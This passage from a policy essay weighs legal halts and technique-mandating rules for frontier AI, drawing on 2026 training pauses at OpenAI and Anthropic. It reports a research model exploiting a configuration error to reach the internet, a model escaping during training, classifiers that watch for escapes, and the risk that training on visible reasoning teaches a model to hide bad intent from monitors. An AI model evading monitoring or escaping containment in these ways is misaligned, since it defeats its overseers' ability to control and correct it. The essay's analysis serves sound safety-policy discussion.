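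Strict rules in one country might send the work to another. There is little evidence of frontier developers relocating, but another country could take the lead even if no company moved. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A country can apply its limit to every model sold there, wherever it was trained, as it does with imported cars. That protects its market but does nothing about a model that escapes during training abroad. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible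 and try hard to negotiate that agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about how long the missing techniques will take, a national deadline can't be enough alone, but the weakness of his remedy is that nobody knows whether China would agree.

A rule may also lock in the wrong technique. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent is the obvious candidate for a legal requirement, and OpenAI relies on it heavily. But training a model until its reasoning looks clean may teach it to hide what it is doing, so a law that required clean reasoning could easily make bad intent harder to detect. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the reasoning, but found that some of its training runs had scored it by accident. When it added a monitor to its training environments in 2026, it designed the monitor so that training would not reward the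 model for evading it. The usual alternative is to regulate results and leave methods open, but no one can yet measure whether a model has hidden aims. A law could instead name a method and let the requirement expire after, say, a year unless the regulator renewed it, though the regulator might renew it out of habit.

### A halt by default: the pauses of 2026

If a rule has no relief provision, a developer that misses the threshold has to stop. No government appears to have halted frontier AI work in this way, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. The main accounts of the summer stoppages are the two companies' posts already cited and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils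 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the model OpenAI held back, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) covers Anthropic's winter delay.

| What stopped | How long | What ended it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and new alignment requirements | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
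| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August | A classifier that watches for escapes, and human review | No figure |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs after simulated attacks, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | A real competitive cost, with no figure |
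| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Perhaps two to seven weeks without an updated flagship |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November | Still in force in early December | Over 100 more staff moving to safety work |

The only dollar figure in circulation is for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, not the two-week pause that followed. Experts told Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing for the investigation. The new precautions may cost more than the pause. OpenAI said its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors, which adds about $20 to every $100 spent on running a monitored model.

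None of the completed training pauses depended on a new discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic both resumed after isolating computers, patching software and adding classifiers, which their engineers broadly knew how to do. Even that was harder than OpenAI expected. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. They found holes in almost every service still connected to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then resumed frontier training without internet access, citing the state of alignment research as one reason for the restriction. In effect, it used containment in place of an alignment technique it did not have. A law could likewise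 let a developer that misses an alignment threshold continue training under strict containment. But this would help much more with training than with release, because customers want models that can use the internet.

GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the situation a technology-forcing rule would create, because the problem was the model's behavior. OpenAI released a newer version instead of waiting for a way to repair the model. It could do this because it had other models in development and still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. If the law had set a threshold that none of its new models could meet, OpenAI would have had only GPT-6 Astra to sell.

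OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to pause and when to resume. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* notes that Anthropic's own pauses that summer were narrower than OpenAI's. Anthropic's winter delay is the most ambitious of these pauses, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that it will last until at least January, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog techtrenches.dev, objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check when training begins.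 It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

These pauses show that a large developer can stop important work without collapsing. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, and the blog reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its delay became news, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The pauses also show how to make a halt more selective. OpenAI checked its work one piece at a time, restarted what it judged safe, and moved safety research to the new secure systems first. A legal halt should make a similar exception for safety research, since researchers usually need to run advanced models to learn how to make them safe, and stopping everything could delay the technique that would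 end the halt. Someone outside the company would have to decide what counts as safety research.

These pauses are much weaker evidence about a halt of unknown length. Companies are most likely to volunteer for a pause when they expect it to be short, so the lengths in the table cannot show how long a search for a missing technique would take. The harm to companies is also hard to extrapolate to a longer halt. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, though the pause lasted only 11 days. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and the blog quotes Amodei as later writing that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A legal halt would reduce this harm by binding domestic rivals too, but it would also give all of them a reason to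 lobby for its end.

The railways are better evidence than the laboratories of whether a government would resist that lobbying, and in their case Congress did not. Amodei's proposed legislation would make resisting easier. According to the blog, he wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A government could enforce this wait much more easily than an open-ended halt, because it would end on a fixed date whether or not anyone had found the missing technique. But the government would still have to decide what to do if the technique had not arrived by then.
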